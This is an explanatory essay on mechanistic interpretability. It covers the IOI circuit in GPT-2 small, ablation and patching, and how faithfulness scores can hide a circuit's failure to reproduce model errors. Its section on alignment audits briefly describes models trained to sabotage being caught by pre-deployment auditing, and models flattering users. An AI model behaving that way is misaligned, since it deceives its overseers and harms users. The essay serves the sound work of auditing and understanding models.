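# Explaining how a model succeeds versus explaining everything it actually outputs

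## What a model outputs and what an explanation can target

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the parts inside a neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. Its best-known results on language models explain how a model gets some answer right. The same models also give wrong answers, divide their probability among several answers, agree with users who are mistaken, and sometimes comply with requests their developers trained them to refuse. Developers now examine models for harmful behaviour before release, so it matters in practice whether an explanation of the right answers also covers these other outputs.

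### From text to probabilities

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities together are the model's output distribution for that input. To write a reply, software picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the tokens before it.

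Most language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's computation as a running sum. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer of the model adds to it. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention heads. A head compares a "query" computed at the current token with "keys" computed at that token and the earlier ones, gives high weight to the positions whose keys match, and moves information from them to the current token. The rest comes from a feedforward block, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

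After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 1 to every logit changes nothing, while a token whose logit is $d$ higher than another's is $e^d$ times as probable. Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum of contributions from components such as attention heads and feedforward blocks, setting aside a rescaling step just before the end. A researcher can therefore measure how much one head raised or lowered a token's logit. A token's probability does not split into a sum this way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component adding 2 to a token's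 logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the token's starting probability.

### A task and its circuit

Much of the work on what circuits explain uses one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is Sara, because Courtney is the one giving. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated prompts of this form from 15 templates and studied how they were completed by GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time across 100,000 prompts.

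A short rule solves the task: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads, in seven groups, that carries out this rule. In the hospital prompt, duplicate-token heads at the second "Courtney" attend back to the first and record that a repetition has occurred and where. Induction heads produce the same result by another route, using information that previous-token heads have stored at the word after the first "Courtney". At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for the subject of the sentence) use this signal to alter the queries of later heads, which then give less weight to both occurrences of "Courtney". Three name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Sara", and raise its logit, while two negative name movers attend to the same name and lower its logit. Eight backup name movers do not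 normally copy the name but take over when a researcher disables the main three.

The negative heads seem out of place in a mechanism for producing the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model "hedge", which reduces its training loss when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later studied one of the two on ordinary text and found a more general function. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". Across the training text, this improves the model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. In an IOI prompt, the word that earlier heads copy is the right answer, so the head lowers its logit.

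This makes circuits hard to judge, a problem Heimersheim and Nanda call unsolved. They warn that an analyst who finds half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to have recovered all of a model's performance.

### Removing parts and swapping them

Researchers assign these roles by intervening on the model while it runs. Ablation replaces a component's activity with an uninformative value and lets the rest of the computation proceed. On the hospital prompt, a researcher might set one name mover's output to zero and measure how the gap between the logits of "Sara" and "Courtney" changes.

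But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the head's usual average. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the head's output with its average over reference prompts that followed the same templates but used three unrelated names. In one such prompt, Alice and Bob might go to the hospital and Charlie might give the bone. Averaging over these prompts keeps the grammar and the presence of names but removes the information that one name repeats. An average over ordinary IOI prompts would have kept that information, because a name repeats in every one of them. To run the circuit alone, they replaced every head output outside it with this average and left the feedforward blocks untouched. The circuit's average gap between the right and wrong names was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56.

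Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity from another run, rather than with an average. Suppose that in a second prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and *Sara* gives the bone, so the right answer is Courtney. A researcher saves the output of the S-inhibition heads on this prompt, then runs the original prompt and overwrites the output of those heads with the saved values. If the logit gap moves toward Courtney, the heads carry something that differs between the two prompts.

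The information they carry depends on the pair. In this pair, both the correct name and its position in the sentence change. Reversing the order of the first two names as well ("Courtney and Sara", with Sara giving) changes the correct name but keeps it in first position. In similar experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity and the position of the repeated name, and that position has the larger effect.

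Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of the copy determines what is being tested. Copying activity from an altered prompt into the original run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. If either of two heads can do a job, disabling only one may not change the behaviour. Wang and colleagues saw this kind of redundancy when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

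Researchers usually interpret that result as backup heads responding to the damage, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer another explanation. They varied the strength of a signal gradually, whereas an ordinary ablation removes it in one step. They found that many of the parts that seem to compensate were already pushing against the signal, in proportion to its size. Weakening the signal therefore weakens the opposition, which looks like repair. On the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach behaved this way. If that is right, the intact model's output is a balance between components that push in opposite directions, and a list of the components that favour the right answer leaves out the ones that oppose it.

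### What an explanation is an explanation of

On the hospital prompt, GPT-2 small outputs "Courtney", while the published circuit, run alone, outputs "Sara". *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses this prompt as an example of a model error that the circuit does not reproduce.

Whether that is a fault in the circuit depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. The least demanding target is how the model reaches the right answer when it does. The rule about dropping the repeated name is an explanation of this sort, and a circuit that output Sara on the hospital prompt would fit it. The rule does not explain why the model sometimes departs from it.

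A more demanding target is the answer the model gives on each input, whether or not it is correct. By this standard the circuit fails on the hospital prompt, because GPT-2 small answers Courtney and the circuit does not. Zhang and colleagues argue that a circuit which answers correctly where the model errs may capture useful computation and still leave out whatever decided the model's choice. They found that the circuits they tested mostly fail to reproduce the model's errors. The model errs on only 884 of the 100,000 prompts in the test pool for this task, so a circuit can miss nearly all of these errors and still look very good on average.

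Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods that includes IOI among its four tasks. They observe that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two aims: finding the components that help a model perform a task, and finding every component with a measurable effect, including harmful ones. They consider both aims legitimate and say the second suits researchers who want the model's full algorithm, including cases where the behaviour is undesirable.

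The most demanding target is the whole output distribution. Even if we know that a model ranks Sara above Courtney, we know little about how probable either name is. Wang and colleagues report that the right name beats the wrong one 99.3% of the time but has a mean probability of only 49%. The average logit gap of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 between the names. On a prompt with exactly these average values, the wrong name would have a probability of about 1.4%, and roughly half of the total probability would go to other tokens. An explanation of why the model prefers Sara to Courtney doesn't account for that half.

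Even the number of errors depends on which tokens are considered. Zhang and colleagues compare only the two names and count an error when the model assigns the wrong one a higher probability. Mueller and colleagues let GPT-2 small produce any token, and on their own prompts it gave the right name 92% of the time.

An explanation that reproduced the model's output distribution exactly on every prompt would also reproduce every answer, right or wrong. An approximate match may not, because a circuit can stay close to the model's distribution on average and still reverse the order of two names on the few prompts where the model errs. Zhang and colleagues saw large gaps on IOI even for circuits fitted to the full distribution.

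An exact match also doesn't prove that the explanation has found the right mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that work differently inside but have identical output probabilities for every input at a given delay. They also compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differ from one another only in their random training seed. All six solve IOI with 98.9 to 99.8% accuracy, but by the paper's main threshold, GPT-2 small needs three heads to carry the answer and each of the others needs two. So a good explanation has to reproduce the model's outputs, but some wrong explanations will also reproduce them.

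### One input and many inputs

"Distribution" can also mean the spread of a model's behaviour over many different inputs, which is easy to confuse with the output distribution. The output distribution gives the probability of each possible next token after a single prompt. An error rate is measured over a collection of prompts, so it changes when the collection does. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence to their prompts that mentions the right name a second time, which interferes with the detection of repeated names, the share of prompts on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. For the same reason, Heimersheim and Nanda caution that a patching result supports claims only about the prompts used to obtain it.

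Suppose a model produces some harmful output in 1% of conversations. It might have a 1% chance of doing so on every prompt, or it might do so every time on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. Real models can mix the two. In the first case, a researcher can study the behaviour on any prompt, as a small part of the model's output distribution. In the second, the main task is to find a prompt that triggers it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the probability that a particular query produces a given behaviour, and shows that the largest such probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries. A model can therefore behave well throughout a small test and still fail somewhere among billions of requests.

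### What an audit asks

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has harmful goals or behaviours. A developer or an outsider may carry one out before or after the model's release. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours.

In practice an audit consists largely of conversations. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the audit that the AI company Anthropic runs before releasing a model. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model from about 700 starting instructions, and a human researcher then reviewed the reports and the most worrying transcripts. The human reader was essential because, for two of the three models that the team had trained to misbehave, individual transcripts contained clear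 evidence of sabotage that the averages did not show. Auditors can also look inside a model, although the investigating agent that Sheshadri and colleagues tested did best with tools that only vary the prompts.

The post *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* lists as a major challenge how to rule out serious problems that an audit missed. This makes looking inside the model attractive, since an explanation might cover prompts that nobody has tried.

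An explanation of success could be enough for some of this work, because the researcher chooses what counts as success. Someone who already suspects a model of flattering its users can treat flattery as the correct output and look for the circuit that produces it, just as Wang and colleagues did with names. But an auditor often does not know which behaviour to look for, and so cannot define the correct output in advance. The model may also give the harmful answer little probability on most prompts, or rank it first only when an unexamined component changes the result, as happens with Sara and Courtney. Does an audit then need explanations that reproduce a model's wrong answers and its whole output distribution, or is an account of how the model gets things right enough?

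## How the score decides what counts as explained

The full model and a circuit run on its own each produce a logit for every token on every prompt. To judge the circuit, a researcher has to reduce these two sets of logits to a score. This discards most of the information, and under some scores a circuit looks like a complete explanation even if it reproduces none of the model's mistakes.

### A ratio of averages

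The most common score is normalised faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit and $\emptyset$ is the "empty circuit", the model with every component ablated. $m$ is the mean logit difference over a set of prompts. $F$ is 0 when the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 when its average equals the full model's. Mueller and colleagues use this form, while Wang and colleagues reported the plain gap between the circuit's average and the full model's, which is harder to compare across tasks.

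*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives two reasons for using the logit difference. It is linear in the residual stream, so researchers can divide it among components, and it is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally. But such components can matter. Suppose "Sara" and "Courtney" together have half the probability, and a circuit raises both logits by 2. Their combined probability rises to 88%, but $F$ stays the same.

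Researchers also choose which wrong answer to use in the subtraction. Mueller and colleagues use the correct answer to the altered prompt that supplies the patched values. They point out that if the altered prompt contains a random new name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one rather than producing the right name. When a task has many acceptable answers, researchers compare groups of answers. For a verb agreement task, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) adds up the logits of all the singular verbs and subtracts those of the plural ones.

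$F$ also depends on the score of the empty circuit, $m(\emptyset)$. If the ablation removes all information about which name is right, $m(\emptyset)$ should be near 0. If it fills in activity from a prompt where the other name is right, $m(\emptyset)$ is negative, because the ablated model gives that other name a higher logit. For a model with a mean logit difference of 2.6 and a circuit with 1.3, $F$ is 0.5 if $m(\emptyset)$ is 0, and 0.75 if $m(\emptyset)$ is −2.6.

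The ablation also changes what the circuit outputs. Zhang and colleagues scored the 26-head IOI circuit under three ablations. Its $F$ was 0.956 with average values outside the circuit, 0.644 with values from individual altered prompts, and 0.906 with constants fitted to keep the output close to the full model's. One automatically discovered circuit reached 1.486. An $F$ above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, which can happen when the circuit leaves out components that work against that answer.

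### Ninety right answers and ten wrong ones

Because $F$ compares averages, errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts, each with two candidate answers. It gets 90 right, with a logit difference of +3, and 10 wrong, with a logit difference of −1. A circuit gives +2.7 on the 90 and +1.7 on the 10. Both average +2.6, even though the circuit answers all 100 prompts correctly.

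The model's mean is (90 × 3 − 10 × 1) / 100 = 2.6. The circuit's mean is (90 × 2.7 + 10 × 1.7) / 100, which is also 2.6. With the empty circuit at 0, $F$ is exactly 1. Yet the circuit scores the right answer higher on all 100 prompts, so it reproduces none of the model's errors. Its values are slightly too low where the model succeeds and far too high where the model fails, and these differences cancel in the average. These numbers are invented, but the same pattern occurs in practice. The IOI circuit with an $F$ of 0.956 reproduces only 15.2% of GPT-2 small's errors.

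One remedy is to compare the circuit with the model on each prompt before averaging. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, define faithfulness this way, for instance as the average absolute gap between the two task scores. In the example, the gap is 0.3 on the 90 prompts and 2.7 on the 10 errors, so the average is 0.54 rather than 0. Half of that comes from the errors, and squaring the gaps before averaging raises their share to 90%.

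Shi and colleagues also proposed a test that ignores the size of the gaps. If a circuit is equivalent to the model, each should outperform the other on about half of the prompts. Our circuit would fail, since the model does better on 90 prompts and the circuit on 10. Of the six circuits they examined, the two that programmers had written into a model by hand passed. The four from trained transformers failed, including those for the IOI, greater-than and docstring tasks. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the docstring task, a small transformer predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.

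A circuit that gives the same answers as the model, but always with slightly less confidence, would fail this test, so failing it does not show that a circuit gives different answers.

### Comparing distributions and comparing answers

KL divergence compares the two output distributions directly. For one prompt it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_M \,\|\, P_C) = \sum_k P_M(k)\,\ln\frac{P_M(k)}{P_C(k)}$$

where $P_M(k)$ and $P_C(k)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token $k$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The model's probabilities weight the sum, so the divergence is large when the circuit gives little probability to something the model considers likely. Researchers usually average it over prompts. It has no reference to the right answer, and it registers the change when a circuit raises both names at the expense of every other word.

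In the 100-prompt example, on the 90 prompts the model gets right, its logit difference of +3 corresponds to a 95.3% probability for the right answer. The circuit's +2.7 corresponds to 93.7%, and the divergence is only 0.002 nats. On the 10 errors, the model gives the right answer 26.9% and the circuit gives it 84.6%, and the divergence is 0.83 nats. These errors account for about 98% of the mean divergence over all 100 prompts, which is about 0.085 nats.

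So KL divergence detects the problem that $F$ missed, but its mean does not show where the problem is. Another circuit might give +1.5 on 100 prompts, all of which the model answers correctly with +3. That circuit reproduces every answer, yet its mean divergence is 0.082 nats, nearly the same as the previous circuit's. A researcher could not use the mean alone to distinguish a circuit that is underconfident on every prompt from one that never reproduces the model's mistakes.

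KL divergence can even give a better score to the circuit that reproduces fewer of the model's answers. This can happen in the example if the model's errors are narrow, with a logit difference of −0.1 instead of −1. Suppose circuit A matches the model exactly on the 90 prompts and gives +0.1 on the other 10, so it misses every error. Circuit B gives +1 on the 90 and matches the model exactly on the 10, so it reproduces all 100 answers. Mean KL divergence is about 0.0005 nats for A and 0.15 for B, which makes A about 300 times closer to the model by this score.

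Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that the scores can rank circuits differently because a small change near a decision boundary can flip an answer, while a larger change elsewhere may not. They also found such reversals in ranking among circuits from real discovery methods. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that KL divergence and the share of changed answers were highly correlated in all their experiments. The two findings are compatible because the scores can rise and fall together over a wide range of good and bad circuits, yet still rank two similar circuits differently.

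The divergence also grows with the confidence of the model and the circuit, even when their disagreement over the answer is the same. If each gives 99% to a different answer, the divergence on that prompt is 4.5 nats. If each gives 99.99%, it is 9.2 nats. A few prompts like this can dominate an average. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which studies whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer, describes a related problem. When one model's answers had become nearly deterministic after reinforcement learning, the paper's KL-based measure became unstable, and large values partly reflected the difficulty of comparing two sharply peaked distributions.

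The third kind of score, exact answer agreement, ignores probabilities and counts matching answers:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_C(x) = \hat{y}_M(x)\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}_M(x)$ and $\hat{y}_C(x)$ are the highest-ranked answers of the model and the circuit on prompt $x$, and the bracket is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. The score compares the circuit's answer with the model's answer, not the correct one, so a circuit gets 0 on a prompt where it is right and the model is wrong. Méloux and colleagues report the complement, the share of prompts where the answers differ, as "circuit error".

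Even this score can be high when a circuit reproduces none of the model's errors, because errors are rare. In the example, the agreement is 90%. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the score into correct agreement and error agreement, which are 100% and 0% in the example.

Exact agreement also ignores confidence. It treats a circuit with a logit difference of +0.1 the same as a model with a difference of +3. If answers are sampled, the model would almost always give the right one, but the circuit would do so only slightly more than half the time. Exact agreement also compares only the top-ranked answers, so if a model clearly favours one answer to a prompt but gives another 5% of the time, a circuit can agree with it perfectly and contain nothing that explains the 5%.

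### Two versions of faithfulness in one benchmark

Because Mueller and colleagues consider both of the aims they distinguish valid, their benchmark gives each its own score. A circuit's faithfulness also depends on its size, which researchers often set with an arbitrary cut-off. To avoid relying on one cut-off, the benchmark evaluates each discovery method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plots $F$ against size. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the connections, then

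$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - F(C_k)\right|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues estimate both areas by joining the measured points with straight lines. CPR is meant for finding the components that help with a task, and CMD for finding every component that affects it.

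A random ordering of connections has a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75 for GPT-2 small on IOI. Random circuits would get these values if they recovered nothing with up to half of the connections in place and then improved linearly up to the full model, since the area under that line is a triangle of area 0.25.

CPR can exceed 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, report a CPR of 3.54 for their own method on IOI in Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google. Averaged over all circuit sizes, the circuits' preference for the right name, measured from the empty circuit, was about three and a half times the full model's. This is a strong result for finding components that help, but the circuits are far from matching what the model outputs, and CPR does not penalise that mismatch.

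The two scores are computed on different circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a method that patches every connection individually has a CPR of 2.30 and a CMD of 0.02. No single series of circuits could have both, because if the area under the curve is 2.30, the area between the curve and the line at 1 is at least 1.30. The discovery method gives each connection an importance score. For CPR, the evaluation adds the connections with the most positive scores first. For CMD, it adds those with the largest absolute scores first, so a strongly harmful connection is added as early as an equally strong helpful one.

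Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying harmful connections. A method that finds strong harmful connections will place them in the small circuits, which lowers $F$ and raises CMD.

This happens, for example, in a made-up model with three components. Two of them add 3 to the logit difference, one subtracts 4, and there are no interactions, so the full model has a logit difference of 2. A method that correctly measures all three ranks the harmful one first. As its circuits grow, $F$ goes from 0 to −2, then −0.5, then 1, and CMD is 1.67. A method that misses the harmful component adds it last, so $F$ goes from 0 to 1.5, then 3, then 1. Its CMD is 1.0, which is better, even though it measures the components less accurately.

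I would locate the fault in the ranking rule rather than in the area that CMD measures.

A circuit that contains both a harmful component and the helpful ones it counteracts can be close to the line at 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark, where teams could choose the circuit for each size themselves. One team filled a fixed share of each circuit with the connections with the most positive effects and chose the rest by the absolute value of their effects. It also dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its CMD scores were especially strong, while a different team had the strongest CPR scores. Arad and colleagues found no overall winner because the best method depended on the score.

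A more important limit of CMD for explaining errors is that it doesn't show whether a circuit gives the model's wrong answers on particular prompts. It uses the same ratio of averages as $F$, so the circuit from the 100-prompt example would have a distance of exactly 0. Arad and colleagues describe CMD more narrowly, as measuring whether a circuit has the same strength of preference for the correct answer as the full model. A good score therefore shows that the circuit has about the right balance of helpful and harmful components on average.

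### The worst prompts

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, made an early attempt to look past averages. They took the published circuits for IOI, greater-than and docstring and searched for the inputs on which each circuit differed most from its model. For each task they sampled 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 altered prompts to supply the replacement activity, and then ran all one million pairs.

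| Task | Mean KL, any pairing | Maximum | Mean KL, matched pairs | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

A divergence of 5.15 nats is large: on a geometric average, the circuit gives the tokens the model favours roughly 1/170 of the probability the model gives them. In the worst IOI case, the prompt describes Tiffany and Sean going to the house and Sean giving a basketball to someone. The model's top answer for the recipient is "Tiffany", while the circuit's is "them".

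Many of the worst IOI prompts involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. They did not test this, and their prompts used only eight objects, so other objects might give worse results.

Much of the size of these numbers comes from how the prompts were paired. In the original studies, an altered IOI prompt kept the same place and object and changed only the names. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any pairing, so the replacement activity could come from a sentence about a different object in a different place. Their defense is that the published explanation of IOI doesn't use the place or the object. When they restored the original pairing, the IOI mean fell to 0.59, but the maximum was still 8.83. In some of the worst cases under the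 original pairing, the circuit makes an error that the model doesn't. For example, when Stephen and Jacob are at the house and Jacob gives a necklace, the model correctly answers "Stephen" and the circuit repeats "Jacob".

The greater-than circuit held up better. Its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases with free pairing. Those cases scored badly because the starting year was late in the century, so few answers were acceptable, while the altered prompt allowed nearly all of them. Results on this task also show that a lower KL divergence doesn't guarantee the same answer. In the worst freely paired case, at 5.31 nats, the model and circuit both answer 95. In the worst matched case, at only 0.60 nats, the model answers 30 and the circuit answers 21, both of which are acceptable.

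A search over samples can miss the worst inputs, so the paper also calculates how many samples a researcher needs to bound a percentile. Suppose the aim is an upper bound on the 95th percentile of the divergence. The researcher draws $n$ independent samples, sorts them, and reads off a value slightly above the sample's own 95th percentile, say at the 96th. This bound is too low only if at least 96% of the samples happen to fall below the true 95th percentile, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. With a safety margin of $\epsilon$ (here 0.01), the bound holds with probability at least

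$$1 - e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence in the example, the exact binomial calculation requires 1,282 samples, while this formula requires 14,979. With the exact calculation, a bound on the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 requires 31,236 samples. Each prompt in the main experiment occurs in 1,000 of the million pairs, so the pairs do not count as a million samples. Treating them as 1,000 samples gives about 92% confidence for the 95th percentile.

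Such a bound leaves out inputs above the percentile. GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name on 0.9% of the prompts in Zhang and colleagues' pool, so a circuit could have a low divergence up to the 99th percentile and still be wrong about all of those errors. The bound also applies only to the distribution that supplied the samples, so it is of little help to an auditor who does not know what users will type.

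### The same answers by different steps

A circuit could match the model perfectly on every prompt and still work differently inside. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which means that an explanation produces the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which means that its steps also match the model's internal steps. Formally, an explanation $E$ is explanatorily faithful over an input distribution $D$ to the extent that the intermediate activations $s_i$ it gives for each layer $i$ closely match the model's activations $x_i$.

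Two rules output "Sara" on the hospital prompt. The first drops the name that occurs twice and outputs the remaining name. The second finds the person who is giving and outputs the other person's name. The rules agree on every standard IOI prompt, so no score based on outputs could distinguish them on those prompts. Their intermediate steps differ, since only the first detects repetition.

Prompts that the model often gets wrong can help distinguish the two rules. If an extra sentence mentions Sara again, both names occur twice, so the repetition rule has no unique answer, while the rule about the giver still outputs "Sara". GPT-2 small's errors rose sharply when Wang and colleagues added such sentences, as one would expect if the model relies on repetition. The rise is hard to explain if the model simply identifies the giver. These errors are some of the best evidence about how the model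 gets other prompts right.

An explanation that matched the model's activations exactly at every layer, including the last, would give the same outputs, even when the model is wrong. So a circuit that answers "Sara" where the model answers "Courtney" cannot be a full account of the model's steps on that prompt. But matching the model's outputs does not guarantee matching its activations, as the pair of networks built by He and colleagues shows.

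A circuit has this problem too, even though it consists of the model's own components, because researchers test it with replaced signals everywhere else. Geng and colleagues call the result "context distortion", meaning that the circuit's components receive inputs they would not receive in the intact model, and so compute something different. A circuit can then score well because it works with the replacement values, not because it contains what the model normally uses. Méloux and colleagues add that several incompatible circuits can satisfy the usual criteria equally well. When they varied several settings of the discovery procedure at once, they obtained many different circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small.

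Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition also depends on $D$. An explanation can match a model's steps closely on the prompts the model answers correctly but match them poorly on the rest, so the choice of prompts is part of any claim about how well the explanation matches.

### Leaving the wrong answers out

Some researchers settle that choice by removing the model's errors before the analysis starts. Mueller and colleagues do this in the part of their benchmark that tests whether a step in a proposed algorithm corresponds to something inside a model. For addition, the step might be carrying the one. A researcher gives the model 17 + 25 and replaces the activity thought to represent the carry with its value from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the hypothesis is right, the model should output 32 instead of 42.

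The benchmark drops every example where the model answers the original prompt or any altered version incorrectly. This is convenient because the proposed algorithm always adds correctly, so it cannot account for a wrong sum such as 41. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining failures as a possible extension. Edin and colleagues filtered more strictly in their experiments on which input words affect an answer. They kept at most 300 examples per dataset, drawn from those that all their models had answered correctly.

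Filtering changes every score in the 100-prompt example:

| Score | All 100 prompts | Only the 90 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised faithfulness $F$ | 1 | 0.9 |
| Mean absolute gap in logit difference | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Mean KL divergence (nats) | 0.085 | 0.002 |
| Answer agreement | 90% | 100% |
| Error agreement | 0% | cannot be computed |

The circuit now looks nearly perfect by KL divergence and agreement. Its $F$ goes down because the excess on the errors had been making up for the shortfall elsewhere. A researcher who saw only the right-hand column would have no reason to suspect that the circuit fails on the other 10 prompts.

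A model can be wrong for many unrelated reasons, so a researcher who wants to know how it adds may reasonably start with the sums it gets right and filter out the rest. The resulting explanation covers only correct addition and supports no claim about the prompts the filter removed.

A milder filter applies to whole tasks. The competition that Arad and colleagues describe used only combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy. That rule excludes Gemma-2 2B on the harder set of school science questions, where it answers 59% correctly, but keeps the larger Llama-3.1 8B, which answers 79% correctly, despite its many mistakes. High accuracy can also exclude a task. Zhang and colleagues left addition and a simple multiple-choice task out of their study of errors because the models had made only seven and five mistakes on the public test sets, too few for a reliable estimate.

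## Whether circuits that reproduce right answers also reproduce wrong ones

A researcher can test whether a circuit reproduces a model's mistakes by keeping them in the data and scoring them separately. Zhang and colleagues did this for eight combinations of model and task. The circuits' scores on right and wrong answers differed most on indirect object identification (IOI) and less on several other tasks. One circuit reproduced both kinds of answer about equally well.

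### Two rates instead of one

Each prompt $x$ comes with a list of candidate answers and a correct answer $y(x)$. As before, $\hat{y}_M(x)$ and $\hat{y}_C(x)$ are the choices of the model and the circuit, here restricted to the candidates. A prompt belongs to the error set $\mathcal{E}$ if the model's choice differs from $y(x)$. Correct agreement, error agreement and the gap between them are then

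$$A_{\mathrm{ok}} = \Pr\left[\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid x \notin \mathcal{E}\right] \qquad A_{\mathrm{err}} = \Pr\left[\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid x \in \mathcal{E}\right] \qquad \Delta = A_{\mathrm{ok}} - A_{\mathrm{err}}$$

A circuit reproduces a model's error only if it gives the same wrong answer. The share of errors it reproduces means little without the share of right answers it reproduces. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a rule that always outputs the repeated name would reproduce all of GPT-2 small's errors, since the repeated name is the only wrong candidate, but none of its right answers. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of each on average.

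When there are more than two candidates, a circuit can miss an error either by giving the right answer or by giving a different wrong one. To separate these cases, Zhang and colleagues propose counting the share of model errors on which the circuit is also wrong, whatever its answer:

$$B_{\mathrm{err}} = \Pr\left[\hat{y}_C \neq y \mid x \in \mathcal{E}\right]$$

The circuit gives the right answer on a share $1 - B_{\mathrm{err}}$ of the model's errors and a different wrong answer on a share $B_{\mathrm{err}} - A_{\mathrm{err}}$. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and the circuit gives the same wrong answer on 40 of them, the right answer on 35 and another wrong answer on 25. Then $A_{\mathrm{err}}$ is 40% and $B_{\mathrm{err}}$ is 65%. The 35 corrected answers suggest that the circuit lacks something that pulls the model away from the right answer. The 25 new mistakes more likely come from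 damage caused by the ablation. With only two candidate answers, as on IOI, the circuit can't make a different mistake, so the two measures are equal.

### Models, tasks and circuits

| Task | Model | Candidates | Errors in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 2 names | 884 of 100,000 |
| Docstring | Four-layer transformer | 14 argument names | 3,536 of 10,000 |
| ARC-Easy | Llama-3.1 8B | Answer letters | 91 of 1,188 |
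| ARC-Easy | Gemma-2 2B | Answer letters | 261 of 1,188 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1 8B | Answer letters | 122 of 586 |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 2B | Answer letters | 237 of 586 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Answer letters | 271 of 586 |
| Subtraction | Llama-3.1 8B | Integers from 0 to 99 | 56 of 1,000 |

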